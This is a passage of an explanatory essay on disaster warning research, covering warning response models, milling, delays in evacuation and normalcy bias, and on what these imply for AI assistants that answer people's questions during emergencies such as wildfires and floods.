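# What disaster warning research implies for AI assistants advising people in emergencies

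## How people respond to warnings, and where an AI assistant comes in

Disaster warning research is the social science of what people do when they learn that a fire, flood, storm or other danger is coming. It began in the United States in the 1950s, with a research programme at the National Academy of Sciences. Its most consistent finding is that people seldom act on a warning as soon as they hear it. They first work out what it means, whether it is true, whether it concerns them and what they could do, usually while looking for more information.

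For most of the field's history, that information came from broadcasters, officials, neighbours and relatives. Some people now also ask an AI assistant, which here means any language model that answers in conversation, whether general or specialised, with or without live data. Most of the research concerns official messages sent to everyone in an area, so how far it applies to an answer that one person asked for is partly a matter of inference.

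### The basic terms

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, such as a wildfire, a tornado or a chemical release. A *warning* is a message telling people that a hazard threatens them and what to do about it. A *protective action* is anything a person does to avoid harm, such as evacuating, sheltering in place or moving to high ground. *Lead time* is the time between the warning and the hazard's arrival.

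In the United States, many warnings arrive as a *Wireless Emergency Alert* (WEA), a short official text that authorities send to all compatible mobile phones in an area, without anyone having to sign up. The text may be based on one of several kinds of official notice. The National Weather Service issues a *watch* when a hazard is possible but its place or timing is still uncertain, and people should get ready. It issues a *warning* when the hazard is under way, imminent or very likely, and people should act. An *evacuation order* is an instruction from a state or local authority to leave a particular area. Researchers use "warning" more broadly, to cover all of these. The differences matter to an assistant because "there is no warning for your street" can be true of the Weather Service's products while an evacuation order is in force.

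### The Warning Response Model

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and arranged the findings as a sequence of steps known as the Warning Response Model.

People first have to hear a warning, and broadcasting it does not guarantee that they will. Some are out of range of the siren, and others have the television on but never really listen. They then form an understanding of the warning, which Mileti and Sorensen define as whatever meaning a person attaches to the message, even if the sender intended a different one. One person hears "flood" and pictures a wall of water, while another pictures ankle-deep runoff. Some people take a 50% probability to mean that the event is certain, while others take it to mean that the event is unlikely.

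People then decide whether to believe the warning, which means judging whether it is real and accurate. Next they personalize it by concluding that it applies to them, their family or their group. Someone who fully understands and believes a warning may still ignore it because they think it is meant for other people. Only after personalizing the warning do people decide what to do, and something may still keep them from acting on that decision. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of a family that decides to evacuate and then cannot find the pet.

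Throughout this process, most people check what they have heard against another message or another person, a search for confirmation that researchers call milling. They go through the steps again with each new piece of information, so their eventual response results from a series of decisions.

Mileti and Sorensen say that the order of the stages can vary from person to person and that people can respond without going through every stage. But the studies do support the idea that earlier stages affect later ones. People are more likely to believe a warning they clearly understand, they personalize it more accurately if they understand and believe it, and they are more likely to act once they have done all three. The evidence is thinnest for the first stage, hearing the warning. Few researchers had studied who hears a warning and who does not, possibly because many took hearing for granted,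 and the findings on how senders can get more people to hear rested largely on simple statistics from single cases.

When any step fails, the person stays put, so an observer can't tell which step failed. This suggests that an assistant faces the same problem. Somebody who types "is this flood warning serious?" may not know what the warning means, may doubt that it is true, or may doubt that it covers their house, and each case calls for a different answer.

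### The Protective Action Decision Model

The other main account starts before any message arrives. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) revised a model, known as PADM, in which environmental cues, social cues and warnings can each set a person thinking. Environmental cues are sights, smells and sounds of the hazard itself. Social cues come from watching other people, such as neighbours packing a car. Hazards differ in the environmental cues they give. A tornado's funnel and roar are hard to mistake, the sea drawing back before a tsunami is easy to misread, and ionizing radiation gives no cue.

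Before people can begin to decide how to respond to a warning, three largely automatic processes have to succeed: exposure (the warning reaches them), attention (they heed it) and comprehension (they understand the words). Each can fail for ordinary reasons. Mountains along the Oregon coast block weather radio signals in many places. When a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, the warnings went out on an English-language radio station, and residents who routinely listened to Spanish-language stations missed them. Many people don't understand terms such as "hypocenter" or "millirem".

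The information then calls up three core perceptions. The first is what people believe about the threat, chiefly how likely it is and what it would do to them. The second is what they believe about the possible protective actions, both whether these work and how much money, time, effort and skill they require. The third is what they believe about the other parties involved, such as authorities, the media and employers, including how expert and trustworthy these are. Lindell and Perry conclude that risk perception usually matters, but that the other perceptions do too, sometimes more.

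With these perceptions in place, a person works through a series of questions.

| Stage | Question | What a clear answer produces |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat? | Belief in the threat |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Motivation to act |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | A set of possible actions |
| Protective action assessment | Which of these is best? | A plan |
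| Protective action implementation | Must I act now? | The action, or a delay |

When people cannot answer one of these questions with a plain yes or no, they ask three others: what do I need to know, where and how can I find it out, and do I need it now? Once they have the missing information, they return to the main sequence. If the answers stay ambiguous, they can keep repeating these steps until it is too late to finish a protective action before the hazard arrives.

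An invented example shows how these factors work together. A woman is at home near dry hills on a weekday afternoon. She smells smoke and sees the man across the street loading his car. At 3.20 she gets a WEA on her phone telling people in "Zone 4" to leave because of a wildfire. Nothing has gone wrong so far, because she has the phone in her hand, reads the message instead of swiping it away, and knows all the words in it.

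She first asks whether the threat is real, and the smoke and the neighbour leave her in little doubt. Next she asks whether she needs to protect herself, but she doesn't know which zone she lives in. She tries her sister, then the county's website, then perhaps an assistant, and after 25 minutes she knows that Zone 4 includes her street. Her options are to leave, or to stay and close up the house. Leaving is clearly better, and she has the minimum that Lindell and Perry require of a specific evacuation plan: a destination (her sister's flat), a route (the south road) and a means of transport (the family's only car). But her husband has the car at work, and he needs 35 minutes to collect their daughter from school and get home. They then ask whether they must go now. The smoke looks no closer, so they take 20 minutes to pack. The drive out of the danger area takes another 30 minutes.

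If the fire reaches the street at 5.20, the lead time was 120 minutes, and the family used 110 of them. Nobody behaved foolishly. The longest delay came from the car being elsewhere, which no wording could have prevented. The longest avoidable delay came from not knowing which streets were in the zone, and a message or an answer that listed them would have saved most of that time.

Lindell and Perry acknowledge that few people follow every stage in exact order, and that a source with enough credibility or power may get people to leave at once without an explanation. They also concede that after decades of theory and data it is "not entirely clear what motivates people to take protective action." The PADM is most useful as a list of questions that a warning message or an assistant's answer can leave open.

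### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers learn about responses to warnings in three main ways. The oldest is to survey or interview people after a disaster about what they heard, when, and what they did. These studies cover choices made in real danger, but they depend on memory, and people who know how the event ended may remember their reasoning as more orderly than it was. Mileti and Sorensen found that the studies available in 1990 varied widely in method and quality.

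Message experiments randomly assign people different wordings and compare their reactions, so a difference in reaction can be attributed to the wording. However, participants face no real hazard. In one experiment described in the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), participants looked at Wireless Emergency Alerts and tweets about five kinds of disaster while researchers recorded their brain activity and noted which messages they chose to share. The results can show how people perceive a flood alert compared with a tornado alert, but not who would have left home. Large general surveys have the same limit. *Enhancing weather services and warnings in Australia* reports on questionnaires given to 4,000 Australians, modeled on a US series that has run every year since 2017, and aims to increase people's *intention* to take protective action.

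Traffic counts, camera footage and mobile phone location data provide the most direct evidence of what people did. They show when people left and which way they went, but little about why, and they rarely show which message a given driver had seen.

What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do, and Lindell and Perry give two reasons. First, people who want to evacuate may have no safe place to go, no safe road, no car, a disability, or a child on the other side of town. They think such impediments explain most cases in which people don't do what they intended. Second, acting takes time and money that people would rather spend otherwise, so they put it off, and many people under hurricane warnings have waited until the last minute to start driving. People answering a questionnaire don't have to overcome these obstacles or spend the time and money. An experiment on intentions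 can still be a fair guide to which of two wordings is better, but it is a bad guide to how many people will leave. The same caution applies to any study in which users say they would follow an AI assistant's advice.

### Panic is rare

Lindell and Perry state that panic rarely occurs in disasters, and that inappropriate responses come more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking. Mileti and Sorensen list public panic and hysteria among the myths that field investigations do not support. They add that people who have just received a warning are eager for information and are rarely overwhelmed by it.

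"Rarely" is a reviewer's judgment and not a measured rate. Mileti and Sorensen also reviewed only warnings for whole communities and excluded the separate literature on fires inside buildings, so their conclusion applies most safely to hazards such as floods, storms and wildfires. For those hazards, it undercuts the usual excuse for vague or soothing messages. Designers who have an assistant soften the facts to avoid frightening people are guarding against something uncommon, and they risk causing the shortage of information that does lead people to make bad decisions.

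### A broadcast and an answer

An official warning reaches people without their asking and uses the same words for everyone. An AI assistant answers one person's question, usually after something such as smoke, a siren, an alert or a relative's call has caught their attention. It can ask about that person's circumstances and fit its answer to them. CrisisChat, a specialised system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, takes questions in ordinary language and gives personalised guidance, beginning with which shelter to go to in a flood.

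In the PADM, the assistant belongs mostly to the side process, at the step where people decide where and how to find something out. When Lindell and Perry described that step, telephone circuits were often overloaded and emergency agencies were busy with other calls, so people turned to the mass media and each other. An assistant adds a source that answers immediately if the network is working.

Several findings may not survive the move from broadcast to answer. This is inference, since the older studies did not compare the two.

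The research on whether people hear and pay attention to warnings hardly applies to those already asking an assistant for advice. An assistant that only answers questions can't help people who haven't noticed the danger, such as someone asleep when the river rises, who needs a siren or a loud phone alert.

Research on what a warning message should contain assumes that the sender chooses the contents, but in a conversation the user's question determines much of what the assistant says. According to State of the Planet, the news site of Columbia University's climate school, most chatbots still depend on users knowing what to ask and how to phrase it. A person who asks how long a drive will take may get a correct travel time and never learn that the road runs towards the fire.

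AI assistants could make it easier to personalize warnings. People who receive a broadcast have to work out for themselves whether they are inside the area at risk, and Mileti and Sorensen observe that in most warning events, most of the people who can hear the warning are safe. An assistant that asks for a person's location can tell them whether they are inside or outside the area, but it can also get this wrong. Lindell and Perry distinguish the PADM from models of health behaviour because the PADM is typically for emergency managers, who address large numbers of people at once, whereas health professionals can fit their help to the stage an individual has reached. A good conversation with an assistant is closer to what a health professional does, and the PADM has offered less guidance for that kind of help.

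Advice from an AI assistant may be less consistent than a broadcast warning. Mileti and Sorensen list consistency as a feature of effective warnings, and a broadcast achieves some of it automatically because neighbours who compare notes have received the same text. If they ask an assistant in different words, they may get different advice.

Other findings seem more likely to apply to AI assistants. People who have no car or are separated from their family are delayed no matter who advises them. The National Academies conclude that people seek confirmation whatever the hazard, the delivery technology or the source, so there is little reason to expect them to stop checking once an assistant has answered. Mileti made the same point about social media, telling Government Technology that the need to hear, believe and confirm is "hard-wired".

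*How Does Chatbot Use Affect Perceptions of Crisis Situations?* (Bruns, 2025) contains notes on research that Shupei Yuan presented at a conference in October 2025. In the first study, about 433 people used one of three versions of a flood information page modelled on the US government's ready.gov: a static page, a page with a comment box, or a page with a chatbot. Chatbot users rated the process as fairer, which was associated with a lower perception of risk. They rated the outcomes as less fair, which was associated with less willingness to evacuate. Yuan suggested that the chatbot's narrow range, which may have led it to repeat itself, could explain the result. A second study, with about 190 people and a different chatbot, found nothing significant. Both studies measured perceptions and willingness when participants faced no actual flood. They do not establish that chatbots make people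 complacent, but they give reason not to assume that a conversation will prompt people to act more effectively than a page does.

### How many people ask an assistant

Many Americans now use chatbots to look things up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about a quarter use chatbots daily, roughly four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% use them to get news. Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) puts overall use at 49%, compared with 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so many people see AI answers without seeking them out.

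Far fewer people use chatbots for news. Across the markets surveyed in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call AI their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette (2026) notes that weekly use is not rising in the UK or the US. A similar share of people use chatbots to follow a single public event. In October 2026, 8% of 5,273 US adults told Pew that they were using them for information about the midterm elections (Fingerlakes1.com, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

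Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions, which 42% report doing. That fits the picture of someone in an emergency who has had a first cue and wants to know more. Chatbot use falls steeply with age. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of its youngest group and 5% of its oldest used chatbots for news, and about three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that they never use a chatbot for anything. Search summaries may also reach fewer people in a crisis than on an ordinary day, because Google turns them off for some queries about breaking news.

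We found no survey of how many members of the public consult an AI assistant during a disaster. Matt Pearce, a journalist in Los Angeles, circulated an informal questionnaire about the January 2025 fires, *Did you use AI during the L.A. wildfires?*, but we found no results from it. The closest study we found is *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026), which questioned 89 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, local groups that do humanitarian work in the war. The respondents were responders, not the people they help, and were recruited through personal networks. The paper does not present its results as representative.

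There is better testimony that the officials who issue warnings use chatbots too. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit staff to use generative AI, but that experts in the field think its use is already pervasive. After Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot's graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, and the graphic was meteorologically wrong. A resident who asked an AI assistant about the wind that day could have received a faithful summary of an official source that repeated another chatbot's mistake.

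## Milling: the search for confirmation before acting

After receiving a warning, most people mill before they act, which means they look for more information, compare what they find and talk it over. They phone a relative, turn on the television, look out of the window or ask an AI assistant. The National Academies call the time between warning and protective action the protective action initiation time, and milling takes up only part of it. People also spend some of it reuniting with family, such as by collecting children from school, and preparing, such as by packing or filling the car with petrol. An assistant mainly supplies information, so milling is the part of the delay it is most likely to change, for better or worse.

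### From crowds to warnings

The term "milling" comes from the sociology of crowds. In emergent norm theory, developed by the American sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, people in an unfamiliar situation find that their usual rules of conduct don't fit, so they watch and talk to one another until they agree on what to do. Milling is this watching and talking, which appears aimless. When smoke drifts into an office and nobody knows where it is coming from, workers look at each other, ask around, and leave once enough of them agree that they should.

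EBSCO's reference article presents the theory as a response to faults in two older ones. In contagion theory, emotion spreads through a crowd from person to person. In convergence theory, a crowd acts alike because similar people have gathered in it. Neither accounts well for people working out together what is going on, which is what matters for warnings.

Sutton writes in *Lessons on rumoring, style, and consistency from a haz-mat message* that Dennis Mileti linked milling to warnings. He used the term for the seeking and sharing of information that follows a warning. In this broader sense, a person alone with a phone can also mill.

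### What milling is not

Someone who is still at home 20 minutes after a flood alert may be milling, but they may also be procrastinating or disbelieve the warning. People who are milling have not reached a conclusion yet and are still looking for confirmation. People who procrastinate know enough to decide but put off acting. A deadline might move them, but more facts about the flood won't. People who disbelieve the warning have already reached a conclusion and have no reason to keep looking.

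Rumour is harder to separate from milling, because both happen when people lack information. Milling is the search for information, while rumouring is filling the gaps with a best guess, which may turn out to be true. Sutton describes an Oklahoma alert in which "EMERGENCY" came just before a distance in miles that began with "3". A reader on social media then reported a "level 3 hazardous materials emergency".

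Counts of people who failed to act on a warning usually don't separate them by reason. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) reports a simulation in which participants received a text reading "Flood risk in your area", and 42% took the recommended action within 20 minutes. Most of the others ignored the message, were unsure whether it concerned them, or waited for confirmation. A more detailed message might have helped the last two groups, but the 42% figure does not show how large they were.

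### Do longer messages reduce milling?

The main experimental evidence comes from *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018), which used mobile alerts to test emergent norm theory. If people mill because they have to work out for themselves what is happening and what to do, a message that explains both should reduce milling. The study found that longer messages did reduce people's inclination to search for and confirm information.

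*Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, an earlier report by the same six researchers (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014), gives the details. The researchers ran seven experiments online with 2,012 volunteers and one in a laboratory with 155 people from southern California. Participants imagined receiving a message on their phone and rated, from 1 to 6, how likely they would be, before acting, to look for more information about what had happened and about what to do. The researchers also asked how likely participants would be to tell other people, but the milling score did not include this item, so it measures intended searching and leaves out much of the social side of milling.

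The laboratory experiment compared four messages about a radiation hazard. One was a standard alert of up to 90 characters, which told people to take shelter but not where or how. The others were improved versions of up to 90, 140 and 1,380 characters. The longest explained that a nuclear explosion had occurred in Los Angeles, named the counties affected, described which buildings protect best, and told parents not to fetch their children from school. The share of participants with a milling score of 9 or 10 out of 10 was 54% for the standard alert, 52% and 54% for the two short improved versions, and 29% for the longest. The three improved versions had the same kind of map and named the same source, so neither can explain the difference in their milling scores. However, the 155 participants were split among four messages, so each percentage is based on only about 40 people.

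The results of the online experiments are less consistent. They tested three hazards at each length, and the table shows the share of participants with a milling score of 7 or more.

| Message length | Radiation | Gunman in a shopping mall | Tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 characters | 67% | 53% | 52% |
| 140 characters | 68% | 38% | 46% |
| 1,380 characters | 51% | 52% | 48% |

Bean and colleagues tested each length in a separate experiment and compared hazards within it, so comparing lengths down a column is less controlled than the laboratory comparison. Still, the longest message did clearly better than both shorter ones only for radiation. The 140-character message did best for the gunman, which may be because people think they already know what to do about one. One emergency manager in a focus group said they would act at once on an alert about a shooter or a flash flood, but would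 try to verify one about radiation.

The evidence that fuller messages reduce milling is therefore good for an unfamiliar hazard and doubtful for familiar ones. It also covers only people's intentions, not their behavior, though Wood and colleagues conclude that longer messages shorten the delay before people respond. Bean and colleagues think people need enough detail about exactly what to do, however much space that takes for a given hazard. This research would not support a 1,380-character answer from an assistant if most of it were general safety tips.

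### How long people delay in real emergencies

The delays in evacuating the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 are among the best documented. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who got out. On average they started to leave six minutes after the first plane hit, but the delay ranged from seconds to 44 minutes. They took about five of the six minutes to decide to go and only about one more to start leaving, even though 74% did something else first, such as gathering belongings or looking for colleagues. Those who did two or more such things had about three times the odds of a slow start.

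A few minutes' delay could matter a great deal. Forty respondents got out in the last ten minutes before their tower collapsed, nine of them in the last three. The survey could not include people who died because they delayed, so it may understate the longest delays.

*Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers* (Kuligowski and Mileti, 2009) used telephone interviews with survivors to look for what predicted delay. People who sought more information tended to delay longer, as did people who obtained more, which is what research on community warnings would suggest. It is unclear whether the search caused the delay, because people who stayed longer for other reasons also had more time to ask questions. The two studies also disagree about risk perception. Kuligowski and Mileti found longer delays among people who saw the event as more serious, while Gershon and colleagues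 found that people who judged it serious at first were much more likely to start leaving quickly. Perhaps alarm makes some people leave and others look for an explanation.

Delays can be far longer when people are at home and the hazard develops slowly. Bean and colleagues surveyed 496 people who had received a WEA during the September 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado. In the alert, the authorities told people to check local media, in effect asking them to mill. Of those who could remember, 87% said they had checked. About a third were already checking before the alert, and almost half were checking within 15 minutes of it.

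Some recipients also got a message with a link to more information. They began avoiding flood areas an average of 112 minutes after the first alert, compared with 298 minutes for people who got no link. The link may not have caused this difference, because the researchers did not decide who got one, and people who had signed up for extra alerts may have been quicker to act anyway. The individual times also varied enormously, and respondents were recalling them at least nine months later. Links can also take up time, since people who followed one spent an average of 48 minutes on the content, and some spent up to four hours.

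### The ambiguity cycle

Searching for information does harm mainly when people don't stop in time. Lindell and Perry explain in the PADM why this may happen. The more of the model's questions a warning leaves open, the more ambiguous it is, and the more time people spend seeking and processing information instead of preparing to act. They usually check a different source through a different channel. That source may settle the question, but it may also answer only part of it or contradict the first, which gives them a new question and a reason to try a third.

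This cycle ends when people get a satisfactory answer, and it has no built-in time limit. People tend to search only when they think they have more time than they need to protect themselves, but they can misjudge both the time they have and the time they need. Nobody can predict exactly when a hazard will arrive, and people leaving ahead of a hurricane fail to allow for how much bad weather and traffic will slow them down.

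One of the experiments by Bean and colleagues gives some support to the first part of this account. Removing the guidance from a long message raised the share of people with high milling scores from 46% to 66%. There is less evidence for the last part, and Lindell and Perry don't estimate how often the cycle takes longer than the time available.

### Fifteen minutes to spare

NIST, the US standards institute that investigated the World Trade Center evacuation, describes an evacuation's success in terms of the time people need and the time they have. If an alert reaches a household 60 minutes before a wildfire does, and packing takes 20 minutes and the drive to safety takes 25, the household has only 15 minutes for milling.

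time for milling = 60 − 20 − 25 = 15 minutes

This best case assumes that someone reads the alert immediately. In Boulder, just over 15% of residents read the first alert when it came out and just over a third read it eventually, so more than half of its readers saw it later. If the household reads its alert ten minutes late, it has five minutes for milling. If traffic then adds ten minutes to the drive, the household is five minutes short even without milling.

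Suppose one exchange with an assistant takes two minutes: half a minute to type a question on a phone, a few seconds to wait for the reply, and the rest to read it and think about it. These times are guesses, and a long reply could easily push the total to three minutes.

| Conversation | Minutes used | Left of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One turn of two minutes | 2 | 13 |
| Six turns of two minutes | 12 | 3 |
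| Six turns of three minutes | 18 | None, and 3 minutes late |

Six turns is not unusual. The user asks whether the alert is real, and the assistant explains wildfire alerts in general. She asks whether it covers her, and the assistant asks where she lives. She gives her street, and the assistant suggests checking the county's map. She checks it and asks whether she should leave now, then what to take, then which road to use. At two minutes each, these turns use 12 of her 15 minutes, not counting the time she spends on the map, and the first three tell her nothing she can act on.

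The calculation also assumes that nobody packs while someone is asking the assistant questions. If the first reply advises the household to start packing while it finds out more, much of the conversation can take place during the 20 minutes of packing. Packing is good to recommend early because the household loses little if the alert turns out not to apply.

### How an assistant can shorten or lengthen milling

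No study above measured conversations with an assistant, so applying the research to them takes an argument.

1. Milling is seeking, comparing and discussing information after a warning and before taking protective action.
2. A person who asks an assistant about a warning before acting on it is doing this.
3. People mill largely because the warning has left them with open questions.
4. They stop sooner if they get an answer that settles those questions.
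5. An assistant's reply can settle a question, leave it open or raise a new one.
6. So consulting an assistant is a form of milling, and the assistant's replies can make it shorter or longer.

The first two premises are true by definition. The evidence on missing guidance supports the third, but the word "largely" is needed because 29% of participants had a milling score of 9 or 10 even after the 1,380-character radiation message. Some people will check a complete answer just because they want a second one.

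The fourth premise is the weakest. The evidence for it is what people said they would do after reading a message about radiation, and people may treat an assistant's answer differently from an official alert. For instance, they may check the answer with another source, in which case consulting the assistant has added a step before they act.

An assistant settles a user's question when it supplies what the warning left out, such as which streets the zone includes or where to go. It leaves the question open when it hedges, for example by replying that the danger depends on local conditions and that the user should follow official advice, without finding out what those conditions are or what officials advise. Asking a clarifying question also takes a turn, and an assistant that replied only with such questions would use up the available time without settling anything.

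Some clarifying questions are still worth asking. The woman near dry hills in the earlier example took 25 minutes to find out that Zone 4 included her street. An assistant with access to the zone map could have told her in two turns if it had asked for her address. A sensible rule is to ask only when different replies would lead to different advice, and to say in the same message what the person should do meanwhile.

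### Confirmation also makes people more likely to act

Milling can be useful. Lindell and Perry note that successful confirmation delays compliance with a warning but can also increase it. Gershon and colleagues found that 40% of the people they surveyed decided to leave the World Trade Center because of information from other people, announcements or the media. Checking can also reveal that a warning is false. According to Science Focus' *Missile threat?*, most people in Hawaii who received the false missile alert of January 2018 turned to social media or major news outlets to verify it, and official word that it was false came 38 minutes after the alert.

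Confirmation can persuade more people to leave, which is a good reason for an assistant not to discourage checking, but how much this matters depends on the time available. Suppose that 60 of 100 households would leave without confirmation and 85 would leave with it, and that confirmation takes ten minutes. If each household has 15 minutes to spare, confirmation gets 25 more of them out in time. If each has only five minutes, all 85 leave five minutes too late, whereas 60 would have left in time without waiting for confirmation.

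An assistant should therefore try to make confirmation quick. It can say who issued the alert, when, and for which area, and link to the original so that the user can check it in seconds. It should also be clear about what it has checked. If it has only read the same alert as the user, its agreement is not a second source, and a user who thinks it is has gained confidence without gaining evidence. (What to do when sources disagree is a question of source credibility.)

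### Milling with other people

Emergent norm theory holds that people work out together what to do, but a private conversation with an assistant leaves the other people out. Someone looking at a phone may not notice the neighbours packing their car. Much of the information people get in emergencies comes from those around them. In Boulder, 74% of people who received a Wireless Emergency Alert (WEA) had also received a message from a relative, friend, neighbour, employer or colleague. In the World Trade Center, 42% of evacuees got information face to face, and half said being told to leave was one reason they left.

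The loss would affect other people too, because someone who is milling often passes the warning on. *The coupled spread of information and potential-driven motion in evacuating agent populations* (2026) presents a computer model in which informed people alert others only while nearby, so guidance that gets them to safety faster leaves them less time to alert others. The researchers did not calibrate the model against any real evacuation, and they offer the result as a hypothesis to test.

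However, being with others does not always make people leave sooner. World Trade Center evacuees who followed a group had about 1.5 times the odds of starting late as those who did not, possibly because groups wait for their members. The neighbours may also be wrong. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain Danger in network experiments* (2020) found that how readily participants responded to information from others depended on how negative it was, not how accurate it was, and concluded that social networks can be poor at passing on truths that people would rather ignore. For someone whose whole street is staying put, an assistant that relays the evacuation order may be the only source that contradicts the neighbours.

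We do not know whether people who consult an assistant pay less attention to those around them. An assistant can still easily reduce this risk by asking what the user can see outside and suggesting that they knock on the neighbours' doors on the way to the car.

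## Normalcy bias and false reassurance

People who mill after a warning are deciding whether what they have seen and heard means danger or has an ordinary explanation. Normalcy bias is the tendency to favour the ordinary explanation even when the evidence suggests danger. McLuckie (1973), in *The Warning System*, a report for the US National Weather Service, defined it as people's tendency "to err on the side of normalcy". They assume that conditions are all right until someone proves otherwise.

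An AI assistant can reinforce this tendency through *false reassurance*, an answer that says or implies there is no alert or danger when there is one. Most of the evidence about people is decades old, while most of the evidence about assistants dates from 2025 and 2026. No study seems to have measured what people do after an assistant wrongly tells them they are safe.

### Optimism, denial and sound inference

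Normalcy bias is useful on most days. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* describes it as a stabilizing function that keeps people from worrying too much about small things. The bias does harm when it keeps people calm enough to delay evacuating.

Normalcy bias is easy to confuse with optimism bias, the belief that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. Someone with optimism bias may accept that the river is about to flood and still expect her house to stay dry, while someone with normalcy bias doubts that anything unusual is happening. In the PADM, the first person gets stuck on the question "do I need to protect myself?" and the second on "is there a real threat?"

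A person in denial has recognised the danger but pushes the thought away because it is frightening. Clearer facts may not help this person, though they should help someone who has misread the situation. All three people look the same from outside, and writers on disasters often use the terms loosely.

Normalcy bias is hard to distinguish from good reasoning. Suppose a wildfire threatens a street on one evening in 1,000. Residents smell smoke on 90% of those evenings, but they also smell it on 1% of ordinary evenings, mostly from barbecues. The smell is therefore 90 times as likely when there is a fire, which raises the chance of a fire from 0.1% to about 8%, so a resident who thinks "it's probably a barbecue" is right.

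Then her phone shows an evacuation alert. Suppose the county sends one on 80% of smoky evenings with a wildfire and on 1% of smoky evenings without. The alert is 80 times as likely if there is a wildfire, so the probability of one rises to about 88%. If she still thinks the smoke is probably from a barbecue, she now has normalcy bias. The numbers are invented, but the same thought can be reasonable at 7.00 and a mistake at 7.05. Even before the alert, the 8% chance of a wildfire justified finding the car keys and checking the county's website.

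A long safe past can mislead people. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 74% chance of staying dry for 30 years, and a house with a 0.1% chance has a 97% chance. Thirty dry years are likely in both, so they are only weak evidence of which house a family lives in. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Normalcy bias* describes a version of this error in societies that treat the small hazards they regularly suffer as the worst that can happen. Its example is building on a flood plain after engineers have stopped the regular minor floods.

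### What the field studies found

The best-known early evidence comes from Denver, where about 3,700 families evacuated because of a flood on 16 June 1965. Drabek and Boggs (1968), in *Families in Disaster*, interviewed a random sample of 278 of them and found that they first reacted to the warnings with marked disbelief, whoever the warning came from.

Dynes and Quarantelli (1973), in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster*, describe how these families decided what to believe. About half first heard of the flood from radio or television, and two-thirds of those were with other family members at the time. Only 9% of households tried to check with officials. Most looked to see how people they knew were reacting. They also report that communities with a tradition of dealing with disasters strongly tend to minimize the danger, so experience does not necessarily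 correct the bias.

The Denver sample included only families who evacuated, and those who disbelieved the warning at first got over it. The study is good evidence that people often start by doubting a warning, but not of how many stay in danger because of that doubt.

Other findings suggest that normalcy bias depends on the situation. In *People's Reactions to Emergency Warnings*, Quarantelli (1984) reports that residents are usually reluctant to leave, whereas tourists and travellers tend to go at the first sign of danger, often before being told to. If the bias were a fixed flaw in human reasoning, it should affect tourists too. They may leave sooner because they don't know what is normal for the place, or because they have no home there to protect.

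Medical studies are a looser comparison. In *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, people judging how urgently a case needed care tended to seek help for complaints that didn't need it, yet often missed real emergencies. A general preference for the ordinary explanation would account for the missed emergencies but not the unnecessary visits.

Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, goes further and argues that the bias isn't strong when people face an alert, but develops afterwards as they try to make sense of what happened. A man who ignored a siren and was flooded will remember thinking "it's just a test", and interviewers will write that down. Researchers don't interview the people who thought the same thing on the many days when it was just a test. This is a serious objection to studies that rely on survivors' memories, as the Denver one did. It doesn't account for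 the delays that researchers can time, but those delays can have other causes, such as not having a car.

### Poor information or faulty thinking

The main rival explanation comes from Lindell and Perry, who attribute poor responses to inadequate information more often than to defective thinking. They don't deny that normalcy bias exists, and they cite research showing that people routinely try to keep seeing their surroundings as normal. One of their examples is the notice to boil contaminated water before drinking it, which often doesn't say whether people should also boil water for brushing teeth, making ice or rinsing vegetables. If someone keeps brushing their teeth with tap water after reading such a notice, the cause is missing information rather than bias.

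A complete message should get most people to act if the problem is missing information, but many will explain it away if the problem is normalcy bias. The evidence is mixed. The fullest radiation message that Bean and colleagues tested in the laboratory sharply reduced intended milling but did not end it.

A case from Hiroshima may be weaker evidence against the information view than it looks. After a landslide killed 75 people there in 2014, the prefecture campaigned to teach residents how to protect themselves. *Can nudges save lives?* reports that the share who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018, yet only 0.74% of people evacuated during the heavy rains of 2018. But a family can know where the shelter is without knowing that their own hillside is dangerous that night. The 0.74% also appears to be a share of all residents, many of whom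 may have had no reason to leave.

Charles Fritz, an early disaster researcher whom McLuckie quotes, wrote that people seize on any vagueness, ambiguity or inconsistency in a warning that lets them interpret it optimistically. This makes the two views easier to reconcile, because it suggests that poor information allows normalcy bias to take effect. An assistant can remove the vagueness, even though it cannot change a user's disposition.

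On both views, therefore, the assistant should give specific answers. If Lindell and Perry are right, stating the facts is enough. If the bias is strong, the assistant should also address the ordinary explanation the user probably has in mind, for example by saying "The smoke could come from a barbecue, but the county ordered your street to evacuate at 7.05." The extra clause takes a second or two to read, so it seems worth including while the question is open.

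### Why a reassuring answer does special harm

According to Quarantelli, a person who turns to others to confirm a warning is likely to believe it if the others agree that the threat is real. If the others express doubt, the person may look for other sources, but is more likely to conclude that the warning was wrong or irrelevant.

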